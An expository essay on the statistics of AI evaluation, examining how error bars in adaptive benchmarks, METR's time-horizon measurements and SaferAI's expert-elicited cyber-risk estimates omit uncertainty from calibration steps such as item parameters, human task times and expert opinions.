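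Most of Hofmann and colleagues' results don't depend on an error bar. With 50 questions per benchmark, Fluid Benchmarking gave smoother training curves than accuracy on 50 random questions, scoring 6.5 instead of 19.1 on their measure of jumpiness. It also predicted a model's rank on a second benchmark of the same skill more accurately, with an average error of 8.8 places instead of 15.2. These figures already include any harm from calibration error, because the question parameters were imperfect.

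When a test can stop early, the stopping point depends on the error bar. In one demonstration, the test ended once the standard error fell below the average gap between neighbouring models on a public leaderboard. This took about 20 questions early in training and more than 80 midway through. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) also stops when the standard error falls below a chosen threshold, subject to a minimum and maximum number of questions. A standard error that omits the calibration term falls below the threshold too soon. If the calibration error alone exceeds the threshold, more questions cannot bring the corrected standard error below it.

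Correcting the error bar would take little work here and no new answers from the model. Hofmann and colleagues fitted the questions with Markov chain Monte Carlo, which produces many plausible sets of parameters. An evaluator could score the same answers under each set, then add the variance of the resulting ability estimates to the average naive variance. This widens the interval but doesn't remove the bias from how the questions were selected.

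Some of the error in the fitted difficulties cancels when two models are compared, as it does with a shared judge. An error that shifts every difficulty by the same amount moves both ability estimates equally. Errors in the difficulties of individual questions cancel only to the extent that both models answered the same questions, and an adaptive test gives different questions to models of different ability. Neighbouring versions in a training run get similar questions, so more of the error cancels between them than between a weak model and a strong one.

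In *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026) calibrated questions on only nine reference models, running each model 40 times on each question. They used the Rasch model, in which all questions have the same discrimination. They then held the difficulties fixed and scored five new models from other families. They state that their standard errors after adding new questions are conditional on the difficulties. To see how much the calibration mattered, they dropped each reference model in turn, refitted the questions and scored the dropped model again.

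| Category | Average standard error, new models | Largest ability shift, dropped model |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.029 | 0.034 |
| Avoiding needless refusals | 0.023 | 0.030 |
| Following constraints | 0.031 | 0.045 |
| Resisting sycophancy | 0.021 | 0.082 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the placement of models is fairly stable, which is true for ranking models that are far apart. But the shifts are large compared with the error bars, since dropping a single reference model moved an ability by one to four standard errors. Drawing nine new reference models would change the abilities more than dropping one. For a simple average of nine independent values, the standard error is 2.8 times the typical shift from leaving one out. The table gives only the largest shifts, so it can't supply a corrected standard error, but it suggests that the naive standard error omits a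 component of at least similar size.

More runs of the same nine models would not solve this. The typical shift in a question's difficulty was 2.5 to 3.6 times what the Rasch model predicts from chance alone, probably because the questions that are hard for one model differ from those that are hard for another. A single difficulty per question can't represent this. Only more reference models, or a richer statistical model of the questions, can reduce that part of the error.

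### Estimating ability and difficulty together

Joint estimation, which NIST's February report also uses, fits abilities and question parameters together, so it has no separate calibration step. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, developed a version that accepts both right-or-wrong marks and the probability a model assigned to the correct option. They calculate sandwich standard errors from all the parameters together, so the standard errors for abilities include uncertainty about the questions. In simulations, these standard errors closely matched the actual spread of the estimates.

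In the simulations, uncertainty about the questions also fell in proportion to one over the square root of the number of models, and uncertainty about ability fell in proportion to one over the square root of the number of questions. Probabilities contain more information than marks, and adding probabilities from 50 models to marks from 100 improved the calibration slightly more than adding marks from another 100 did. Using probabilities could help when few models are available for calibration, but some companies don't release them, and models that reason before answering may not have a directly usable probability.

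Adding a new model to a joint fit requires either refitting everything or holding the question parameters fixed. Takayama and Shimizu held them fixed in part of their analysis of MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark with 57 subjects. They did this for 22 models that appeared in both of their data sources, and called the resulting standard errors "fixed-item SEs", explaining that these leave out uncertainty in the question parameters. Because the calibration used 6,544 model entries, the omission probably matters much less than it would with 102 models or nine.

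The same comparison shows an error that joint estimation does not remove. The 22 models tended to get higher abilities from the source that marked only their top choice than from the source that used their probabilities. Much of the difference arose because a model that gives the right option a 60% probability gets full credit when only its top choice counts. Fitting both sources together averages two measurements that disagree systematically, and the standard error doesn't include that disagreement.

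### Few, related and often weaker calibrators

Exam boards can calibrate questions on thousands of largely unrelated people, but there are far fewer language models, and many are variants of the same original. Of the 192 models in Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' study, 36 came from Alibaba's Qwen family. Standard errors for question difficulty usually treat the models as independent, and Takayama and Shimizu warn that related models can violate this assumption. If 102 models came in families of six, and answers to a question from models in the same family had a correlation of 0.5 after allowing for ability, the estimate of its difficulty would be only about as precise as one from 29 independent models. Evaluators can account for this by resampling whole families in a bootstrap, provided there are enough families.

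*Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compares fitting methods across 18,000 simulated conditions based on six benchmarks. The classical methods could become infeasible on large benchmarks, while the faster ones could give unreliable question parameters and rankings when there were few models or their abilities were far from normally distributed. Both situations are common, since models often cluster by generation and size.

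People usually most want to measure the newest models, which tend to be at or above the top of the calibrators' ability range. There, the shared error from the calibration sample is larger and the questions are less informative. By the formula above, the shared error with 102 independent calibrators would have a standard error of 0.10 at ability 0 and 0.23 at ability 3. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) examined 12 models on 29,309 questions and found that 88% of the questions had almost no information at the strongest model's ability, according to their point estimates. Averaging over the uncertainty in difficulty reduced that share to 6.5%, because a question that looks far too easy may be harder than estimated.

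Mandujano Reyes also reports that only 2 of the 66 pairs of models were clearly separated. Sampling error is unlikely to explain this, because with so many questions the standard error of a model's accuracy is at most 0.3 percentage points, and the estimated abilities ranged from about −7 to 7. The width of the intervals probably comes from the approximation used to compute them. Mandujano Reyes checked how well the approximation predicted individual answers, which doesn't show whether the ability intervals have the right width.

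Standard errors don't account for the problem that arises when a model outperforms all the models used for calibration. Hofmann and colleagues point out that questions no calibrating model solved all get effectively the same maximum difficulty, though some may be much harder than others. An adaptive test soon gives a stronger model these questions. Hofmann and colleagues recommend refitting the question parameters regularly with newer models.

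Wang and colleagues instead generate new questions near the new model's level and calibrate them on the old reference models. In 7 of their 20 combinations of model and category, the new model fell outside the reference range. Falcon-H1R-7B, for example, had an estimated ability of 3.60 at refusing harmful requests, while the reference models ranged from −0.76 to 1.05. Adding new questions to the full set lowered its estimate to 3.28, and adding them to only the questions chosen by the adaptive test lowered it to 3.12. For phi-4, the corresponding estimates were 2.26 and 2.80, with standard errors of 0.026 and 0.048, so the choice of questions changed the estimate by far more than either standard error. The new questions' difficulties are also extrapolated, because under the Rasch model even the best reference model has only about a 10% chance of passing a question with a difficulty of 3.3.

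## METR's time horizon, which rests on task times measured on people

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long people take to complete it, rather than estimating it from older models. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) defined a model's 50% time horizon as the time people take to complete tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Models usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours.

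### From human times to a horizon

Time Horizon 1.1, the suite METR used for most of 2026, has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out the file most likely to contain a password, take a person a second or two, and the longest take up to 30 hours.

METR first pays skilled professionals to do the tasks under the same conditions as the models, with bonuses for succeeding and for being fast. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which averages the logarithms, so one hour and four hours give two hours. Each model then attempts each task about six to eight times, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve for each model:

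$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log h-\log t)}}.$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success on a task with human time $t$, and METR estimates $h$ and $\beta$ from the model's results. At $t=h$ the chance is 50%, so $h$ is the horizon. The slope $\beta$ determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With a slope of 1 and a horizon of two hours, the model should succeed on 80% of attempts at 30-minute tasks and 20% of attempts at eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is therefore 30 minutes. The formula is close to the item response model, but uses log human time instead of a fitted difficulty.

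Timing people is the calibration step, and the human times are the nuisance parameters. In the original suite, METR had human times for 148 of 169 tasks, and researchers estimated the times for the other 21. Excluding the 66 shortest tasks, METR had 286 successful human attempts, or about 3.5 for each remaining timed task. For the larger suite, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports about four attempts per task, not all successful. METR had no usable timings for 29% of those tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

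For seven research-engineering tasks in the original suite, METR set the human time at eight hours rather than measuring it. It asked people to get the best result they could in eight hours and used their average score as the pass mark, so the calibration error for these tasks is in the pass mark, not the time.

Kwa and colleagues measured task difficulty by how long people take, partly because human time is easy to interpret. This also makes each model's horizon independent of which other models METR has tested, whereas difficulties fitted to models' answers change with the set of models.

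### What METR's intervals include

METR's bootstrap draws task families (groups of similar tasks) at random with replacement, then tasks within each family, then attempts within each task, and refits the curve every time. Each task keeps its recorded human time in every resample. In a March 2026 note on its modelling assumptions, METR describes noise in the task lengths as important and "currently not included in the model". In a separate check, Kwa and colleagues multiplied every task time by a random factor to see how much the forecast date of a one-month horizon would move. They didn't use this check to widen any model's interval.

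This omission affects the estimated variance less than it seems to. When the bootstrap drops or repeats a task, it also drops or repeats the error in that task's recorded time. If those errors are independent between tasks, the spread of the resampled horizons already reflects them. The interval still leaves out any bias the noise causes and any error shared by all the tasks.

The published intervals are already wide.

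| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.8 hours | 1.8 to 20.4 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The first row comes from METR's January 2026 note on the metric's limits, the second from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), and the third from The Decoder. Opus 4.5's interval is for the original suite. METR (2026) then raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which narrowed the intervals for recent models. Only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that the times for long tasks are more often guesses.

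METR updated its measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), using a new suite that includes much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. A working week is well beyond the range the earlier suite could measure reliably, so this result depends on the new tasks and the human times assigned to them.

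### Why more tasks don't remove the error

The Murphy–Topel formula works for a fixed set of nuisance parameters, such as a judge's two error rates, whose estimates become more precise as the calibration data grow. METR's suite has 228 human times, each based on a few people or one expert's judgement. A suite of 1,000 tasks would have 1,000 human times, each as uncertain as before. This is the incidental parameters problem, an extreme case of the bias from many nuisance parameters that Cattaneo and colleagues warned about.

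The formula's tangent-line approximation also leaves out the squares of the calibration errors. This is harmless when the errors are small, but with noise of the size METR measured, the geometric mean of three people's times is typically off by a factor of about 1.6. Overestimates and underestimates tend to cancel across tasks, but their squares are all positive, so the sum of the squares grows in proportion to the number of tasks. The squares therefore bias the fitted curve by about the same amount however many tasks METR adds.

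### Classical and Berkson error

Whether noise in a predictor causes this bias depends on how the noise arises. In classical error, the recorded value is the true value plus independent noise, as when a few people time a task and happen to be fast or slow. In Berkson error, the true value is the recorded value plus independent noise, as when someone assigns the same round figure to a group of tasks whose real lengths vary around it.

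Suppose a model's success rate is 80% on tasks that truly take one hour and falls by 10 percentage points each time the length doubles. The true horizon, where the success rate is 50%, is then eight hours. Suppose also that each recorded time is either half or double the true time, equally often. In the classical-error case, half the tasks truly take one hour and half take four. In the Berkson case, these are the recorded times instead.

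| Kind of error | Recorded time | True times behind it | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 80% |
| Classical | 2 hours | 1 hour and 4 hours | 70% |
| Classical | 8 hours | 4 hours | 60% |
| Berkson | 1 hour | 30 minutes and 2 hours | 80% |
| Berkson | 4 hours | 2 hours and 8 hours | 60% |

With classical error, the success rate falls by only 5 percentage points per doubling of recorded time, and a line through the three data points reaches 50% at 32 hours, four times the true horizon. With Berkson error, the line still falls by 10 percentage points per doubling and reaches 50% at eight hours. A logistic curve behaves similarly. Berkson error flattens it slightly but doesn't move the 50% point, provided the errors are symmetric on the log scale.

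Classical error rotates the line about the middle of the task range, two hours in this example. It therefore has no effect on a model with a two-hour horizon, but it overstates the horizons of stronger models and understates those of weaker ones.

### METR's estimates of the bias

METR measured the noise in its task times by comparing different people's times on the same task, and by comparing researchers' estimates with later timings. About 80% of individual timings were within a factor of three of the task's true length, and about 80% of estimates were within a factor of four.

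METR then used SIMEX (simulation and extrapolation), which adds extra noise to the human times, refits the curve, and records how the horizon changes as the noise grows. Extending that trend backwards gives an estimate for data with no noise. For Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, a drop of 36%. METR found no substantial effect on the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5, as expected if their horizons were nearer the middle of the range.

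A rough calculation gives a bias of similar size. If task lengths are spread evenly on a log scale over a factor of 10,000, noise at METR's measured levels makes the curve about 5% too shallow. For a model whose true horizon is 100 times the middle of that range, the estimated horizon would then be about 30% too long. The real bias could be larger, because people have timed the longest tasks least.

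METR puts little weight on its exact SIMEX figures. When it added as much noise as it thinks the data already contain, the effect on Opus 4.6's horizon ranged from no change to a 150% increase. SIMEX also assumes classical error. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that adding noise changes the results in much the same way when the existing error is Berkson, so the method can correct a bias that isn't there. METR's timings probably have mostly classical error, but expert estimates could contain either kind. METR could check this using tasks that have both an estimate and timings. If the timings rise one for one with the estimates on a log scale, the error in the estimates is Berkson. If they rise more slowly, at least part of it is classical.

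The March note also compares noise in human times with other sources of uncertainty. The table gives the effects for recent models.

| Source | Effect on the 50% horizon | Effect on the 80% horizon | Included in METR's intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the suite | Often a factor of 2 either way | Not given separately | Yes |
| Shape of the success curve | Down by up to 35% | Up by up to 100% | No |
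| Using only private tasks | Usually small, but down 40% for Opus 4.6 | Usually down | No |
| Noise in human times | Down by perhaps 30%, possibly 0 to 60% | Up by perhaps 20%, possibly 0 to 50% | No |

The curve's shape matters because models sometimes fail very easy tasks. A steep logistic curve gives such failures almost no probability, so fitting them requires a shallower curve, which puts the 50% point further out. When METR changed every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change improved its results.

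METR says, correctly, that the choice of tasks remains the largest source of uncertainty and that most reasonable alternatives stay inside the existing intervals. This is weak reassurance, because most of the alternatives lower the 50% horizons of recent models, and an estimate could be a third too high and still fall within an interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR kept the two-parameter curve because it is easy to understand and the suite has too few tasks to support many more parameters.

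### Errors that all the tasks share

If the people METR timed were all half as fast as the people whose speed should count, every human time and every model's horizon would be twice as long as it should be. A bootstrap over tasks can't detect this error because every task's time is off by the same factor, and adding more tasks wouldn't reduce the error.

The two-step formula does fit this kind of error. The only nuisance parameter is now the common factor, and an error in its logarithm shifts the logarithm of the horizon by the same amount, so the derivative is 1. The published interval for Opus 4.6 implies a standard error of about 0.64 in the log of its horizon. If the common factor had a standard error of 25%, the corrected interval would be only about 6% wider on the log scale. If the standard error were a factor of 2.3, the interval would be about 64% wider.

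The figure of 2.3 comes from ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), a reanalysis from late November. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3. A whole group is unlikely to be that slow or fast by chance alone. It is much more plausible that METR's group differs systematically from the group a reader has in mind. On a few issues from METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained that code. The models' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times, but lower than the maintainers' times would predict.

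METR bases its task times on skilled people who are new to the project, and says that a two-hour task is best understood as two hours for a new hire or freelancer. Whose time to use is a choice, so it has no sampling error, and the confidence interval doesn't include how much the time horizon would change if the times came from experienced employees.

Other conventions also affect the level of the horizons, and METR says in its January note that different choices could change them by a factor of more than 1.25. One such choice is to average the human times with a geometric mean. An ordinary average would raise those times by about 25%, and METR's noise measurements imply about the same difference with three or four people per task. Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because it predicts models' success better.

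Another is the decision to ignore failed attempts. If someone gives up after five hours, the task would have taken them longer than that, so leaving out failures makes the human times too short. ErnestScribbler found that counting failures raises horizons by 28 to 47%. METR says it left them out because people often failed for reasons that don't apply to models, such as boredom or missing expertise, and because its payment scheme encouraged people to give up early and move on. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge the resulting bias and say it is worst for long tasks, where people often succeed less than half the time.

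Noise in the human times makes the strongest models' horizons too long, while ignoring failures makes them too short. The corrections for these two errors are too imprecise to show which is larger.

### The level and the trend

An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor changes the level of the horizons but not the trend. If all horizons are twice as long as they should be, their doubling time is still correct. The ratio between two models' horizons is also unaffected, much as a shared judge's calibration error largely cancels in a comparison.

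The trend changes only if the error depends on task length. METR's longest tasks are roughly 10,000 times as long as its shortest, a range of about 13 doublings. If METR overestimated the longest tasks by a factor of two and the shortest not at all, with the error growing steadily in between, the scale would gain one extra doubling. Horizons would then seem to grow about 8% faster than they do. This is why METR trusts the long-run trend more than any single horizon. This is consistent with ErnestScribbler's results, in which the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

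Independent noise also has a small effect on the trend, because classical error stretches horizons away from the middle of the range. ErnestScribbler found that including the uncertainty in individual human times widened the models' intervals by 14%. If the analysis redraws human times as well as tasks, the 14% probably overstates the uncertainty that was missing, since resampling the tasks already captures part of the noise.

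The trend matters much more than the level for forecasts. Kwa and colleagues calculated that for o1, an OpenAI model with a horizon of 39 minutes, halving the horizon would delay the forecast date of a one-month horizon by 0.6 years, whereas doubling the doubling time would delay it by 4.8 years. METR says it built and timed only as many tasks as it needed for a robust trend, because both steps are very expensive. The level matters more to someone who wants to know whether a particular model can already do a day's work.

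Recent changes in the trend are less certain than the long-run average. According to METR's January note, horizons had grown about sixfold in nine months, a doubling time of about 3.5 months. If the tasks that determine the newest horizons really take people half as long as recorded, and the other recorded times are right, the growth was only threefold and the doubling time was 5.7 months. METR's Tom Cunningham has raised this concern, because people haven't timed most of the longer tasks. Bias from classical error could have a similar effect, since it mainly inflates the newest horizons.

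Kwa and colleagues found a case of length-dependent error when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues with time estimates from annotators. For issues that the annotators expected to take less than 15 minutes, Kwa and colleagues used 3.9 minutes as the typical time, but the four that they had people try took 33 minutes on average. For issues in the one-to-four-hour group, they assumed 120 minutes, which was close to the 132 minutes that two people needed. The measured times for the two groups are therefore two doublings apart, while the assumed times are almost five doublings apart. The doubling time of the horizon came out at about 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks. An error of this size would shorten 143 days to about 58, which is enough to explain the whole gap, although the evidence for it comes from only six tasks.

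ErnestScribbler describes an error of this kind that the available data can't rule out. If METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short relative to the times for easier ones, and horizons would be growing faster than the plot shows.

### Modelling difficulty given human time

Even a perfectly measured human time wouldn't determine how hard a task is for an AI system. Nguyen and Fithian therefore gave each task a hidden difficulty that depends on its human time, its family and a random term specific to the task. They fitted this model to the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks. They estimated the curve relating difficulty to log human time from the data instead of assuming a straight line.

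The curve is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. For six systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, the new estimates differ substantially from METR's, and some fall outside its 95% intervals. For the strongest systems, the two methods give nearly the same curves.

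To test the model, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly fitted it to four fifths of the task families and predicted results on the rest. Its average predictions were better on all 12 of their measures than those of a logistic curve with one slope for all systems. That curve did better than METR's usual method on 11 of the 12. This is good evidence for the flat region, but it doesn't test the human times, which Nguyen and Fithian explicitly assume METR measured well enough.

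In their approach, the random term absorbs both real differences in difficulty and errors in the recorded times, so the fitted curve gives the chance of success for a given recorded time. That curve is right for predicting a model's success on a new task that METR times in the same way, whatever kind of error the times contain. Classical error causes bias when a reader treats the horizon as true human time or applies it to tasks with more carefully measured times.

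Zhao's reanalysis shows how much the human task times can affect a finer conclusion, such as whether a model's risk of failure rises or falls as a task goes on. Zhao used repeated attempts at the same task to estimate a value for each model. Under the study's assumptions, a value below 1 means that the risk rises. With all of the Time Horizon 1.1 tasks, the 95% interval was entirely below 1 for nine of the ten leading models. With only the tasks whose times were measured on people, this was true of none of the ten. With only the tasks whose times were estimated, it was true of none of the six models Zhao could analyse.

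Smaller sets of tasks give wider intervals, but the estimates also changed. The median across all eligible models was 0.66 with all tasks, 0.78 with timed tasks and 0.98 with estimated ones. Zhao suggests the cause could be errors in the human times or differences between the kinds of task in each group, but the data don't show which. Adjusting for noise with SIMEX lowered the median for leading models from 0.52 to 0.43, which would strengthen the case that risk rises during a task. If the errors are Berkson, however, this adjustment overcorrects.

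## Benchmark results converted into risk estimates by experts

A benchmark score or a time horizon measures what a model can do, not how much harm it could help someone cause. Little data connects the two, so researchers have asked experts to estimate the connection. These estimates serve as the calibration step, so the nuisance parameters are opinions rather than measurements.

SaferAI, a French nonprofit that works on AI risk management, ran a pilot in early 2025 in which experts converted benchmark results into risk estimates. The pilot, described in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), used Cybench, a benchmark of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions. Each puzzle's difficulty is measured by its first solve time, which is how long the fastest human team took. In the scenario, a criminal group has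 used targeted emails to get into a large company and now needs working malware. Professional forecasters in another study had estimated the group's chance of success without a language model at 25%.

The experts saw five puzzles in order of rising difficulty. For each puzzle, they estimated the group's chance of success, assuming the group had full use of a model that could solve that puzzle but none harder. Each expert made an estimate alone, discussed it for five minutes in one of two groups of experts, and then revised it. Nine experts took part and seven answered every question. Murray and colleagues excluded two who had misunderstood the question, leaving seven experts for the first two puzzles and five for the others. The table gives their final estimates, with standard errors that treat the experts as independent.

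| Puzzle | First solve time | Group A | Group B | Average | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | 28, 29, 28, 28% | 25.5, 30, 25.5% | 27.7% | 0.6 points |
| Network Tools | 42 minutes | 45, 41, 35, 45% | 27, 28, 28% | 35.6% | 3.1 points |
| Unbreakable | 123 minutes | 40, 32, 45% | 30, 30% | 35.4% | 3.0 points |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 244 minutes | 60, 55, 60% | 33, 33% | 48.2% | 6.3 points |
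| Frog WAF | 330 minutes | 70, 70, 75% | 38, 38% | 58.2% | 8.3 points |

Murray and colleagues summarise the results as a 30–35% chance of success with the models of the time and 40–65% with a model that solves the whole benchmark. The five final estimates for Frog WAF, the hardest puzzle the experts saw, fall into two groups, with none between 40% and 65%, and the average lies in the gap between the groups.

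### The curve and a model's place on it

Murray and colleagues fitted a curve through the estimates, which gives a probability for any level of difficulty. This is the calibration step. The test step is finding the hardest puzzle a model can solve, and the evaluator then reads off the probability at that point. If $x$ is the model's limit and $f$ is the curve, the two-step formula becomes

$$\operatorname{Var}\big(\hat f(\hat x)\big) \;\approx\; f'(x)^2\,\operatorname{Var}(\hat x) + \operatorname{Var}\big(\hat f(x)\big).$$

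The first term is the test error multiplied by the squared slope of the curve. The second is the error in the curve's height, which carries over unscaled to the final probability. There is no cross term if the experts' errors are unrelated to errors in testing the model.

The next table applies this to the published estimates. In the first two rows, the evaluators can't tell which of two neighbouring puzzles is the model's limit, so they consider both equally likely and report the midpoint. In the third, they know the model always solves Frog WAF and take that as its limit.

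| Model's limit | Probability | Error from the test | Calibration error, independent experts | Calibration error, one opinion per group | Calibration's share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun or Network Tools | 32% | 3.9 points | 1.7 points | 3.8 points | 15–48% |
| Pickle Jail or Frog WAF | 53% | 5.0 points | 7.3 points | 15 points | 68–90% |
| Frog WAF, with certainty | 58% | 0 | 8.3 points | 17 points | 100% |

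Most of the uncertainty comes from the experts when the model is strong, but the test contributes at least as much as they do when the model is weak.

The column that counts each group as one opinion is more realistic, because almost 99% of the variance in the Frog WAF estimates is between the groups and the experts talked to each other before revising. On Pickle Jail, one member of group A moved from 40% to 55% after the discussion. The experts are therefore clustered, like questions about the same passage in a reading test. With only two clusters, the standard error of 17 points is very uncertain, and the usual small-sample interval would extend below 0% and above 100%.

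Uncertainty about the model's limit also comes from differences between tests, as well as from chance. Cybench tested eight models. Most solved some puzzles with first solve times below 11 minutes, and none solved a harder one without guidance. The US and UK AI safety institutes then tested five models, including some of the same ones, with their own supporting software. Every model reliably solved at least 11 of the 14 puzzles with times up to 32 minutes. On a straight line between the first two averages, moving the limit from 11 to 32 minutes raises the probability from about 29% to 33%. Repeating either test many times would not reveal this difference.

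First solve time is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. Unbreakable took the fastest team three times as long as Network Tools, but the experts' average estimate didn't rise. Two experts lowered their estimates, although a model that can solve tasks up to Unbreakable should also be able to solve Network Tools. One of them explained that Unbreakable was more tedious but needed less creativity.

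### Whether disagreement among experts is sampling error

One view is that the experts are a sample from a larger population, just as benchmark questions are a sample of possible questions. Five other experts would have given a different average, and asking more experts reduces this sampling error. If the experts are independent and their estimates vary as much as they did for Frog WAF, the standard error would fall from 8.3 points with five experts to 2.6 with fifty. The Murphy–Topel formula then applies as usual, with the variance of the experts' average in $V_1$.

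The resulting interval is for the average opinion of all such experts. Even for that purpose, the sample must be something like a random one, and SaferAI's experts were those who accepted an invitation. More importantly, the average opinion of a profession can be wrong.

On the other view, the target is the criminals' actual chance of success, and each estimate contains an error that all the experts share as well as one of their own. If the shared error has a standard deviation of $\tau$ and the individual errors have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the variance of the average of $n$ estimates is

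$$\tau^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

Adding experts reduces only the second term. If the shared error were 10 points, the standard error for Frog WAF would be 13 points with five experts and 10.3 with fifty. The spread of the answers gives no information about $\tau$, because a shared error moves every answer in the same direction.

The pilot had several possible sources of shared error. Every expert received the same 25% starting figure, which was itself an estimate. Some participants also said that seeing the puzzles in order of difficulty had nudged them to raise their estimates each time.

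An evaluator who takes the second view can still use the Murphy–Topel formula by adding $\tau^2$ to $V_1$, but $\tau$ has to come from judgement or from experts' past accuracy on similar questions whose answers are now known. Without such a record, nobody can check the interval's coverage, so the "95%" is a degree of belief.

The second view fits the pilot better, because the groups disagreed about a question of fact. Group A argued that many criminal groups have limited technical skill, so a model that solves hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B argued that real malware development involves many connected problems, that isolated puzzles reveal little about it, and that few criminals know how to use a model effectively. A larger panel would better estimate how many experts hold each position, but it wouldn't show which position is right. Murray and colleagues similarly conclude that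 more puzzles of this kind won't help. They recommend tests closer to real attacks, such as uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without a model.

Experts disagreed partly because some made different assumptions about what the question meant. They asked whether the model solves the puzzle once or consistently, how well defended the company is, and how much time the criminals have. A clearer question would remove this part of the spread, which comes from neither sampling error nor ignorance about the world.

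### Drawing from the experts' distributions

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, SaferAI, December 2025) covers a whole attack instead of one step. It calculates the expected annual damage by multiplying four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. The chance of success is usually itself a product of several probabilities, one for each step the attacker has to complete.

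For each factor and each level of model capability, an expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. The researchers fit a distribution to these answers. For probabilities they use the beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 1 and can be skewed in either direction. For quantities such as damage they use a PERT distribution, a version of the beta distribution with limits other than 0 and 1.

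A Monte Carlo simulation then picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions, and calculates the annual damage. It repeats these steps many times, and the spread of the results represents the uncertainty in the damage. This closely resembles the bootstrap used when a calibration is published without its raw data.

The simulation's main advantage over the analytic correction is that it doesn't replace curves with tangent lines. Suppose the expected damage is $100 million, the chance of success is known, and the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage per success have independent errors, each with a standard deviation of half the quantity's mean. The delta method gives a standard error of $87 million and a 95% interval from −$70 million to $270 million. If the three quantities follow lognormal distributions (their logarithms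 are normal), the middle 95% of simulated results runs from about $14 million to $356 million. The delta method's interval includes negative damage, which is impossible, and misses much of the upper tail.

Applying the analytic formula to the logarithm of the damage would fix the problem in this example, because logarithms turn products into sums. It wouldn't help when the experts' estimates form two separate clusters, because a normal curve has only one peak.

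*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of attack. Nine human experts supplied estimates for one of them, ransomware against small and medium-sized companies. The resulting distribution of total risk was so skewed that a few very high simulated values pulled the mean above the middle half of the values.

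Using one expert for the whole calculation also preserves the correlation between answers to different questions. Suppose one expert thinks AI will double both the number of attackers and the damage, and another thinks it will change neither. Drawing one expert at a time multiplies the total by four or one, for an average of 2.5. Drawing an expert separately for each factor would also produce combinations that neither expert believes in, and the average would be 2.25.

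This design also preserves disagreement between experts. The result is a mixture of their distributions, so its spread doesn't shrink towards zero as more experts join. Mixing the five point estimates for Frog WAF gives a standard deviation of about 17 points, and fifty experts who disagreed in the same way would give the same figure. The spread between experts still doesn't reflect an error they all share, though they may widen their individual ranges to allow for one if they're aware that they could all be wrong.

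### What the simulation takes for granted

The simulation's accuracy depends on the ranges the experts give. In the ransomware study, Murray and colleagues checked whether each expert gave wider ranges when their best guess was further from the group's average. The correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, so some experts' ranges tracked their distance from the average much more closely than others' did. This doesn't test whether the ranges contain the truth, and the researchers acknowledge that all the experts might be far from it. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues propose registering predictions before uplift studies, which would test this.

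For the other eight kinds of attack, they used five simulated experts, each an instance of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a different professional background. On the ransomware model, the simulated experts matched the human experts' probabilities to within 6% on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. They also disagreed with each other less than the human experts did. This agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, because experts simulated by the same language model are likely to share many of its errors.

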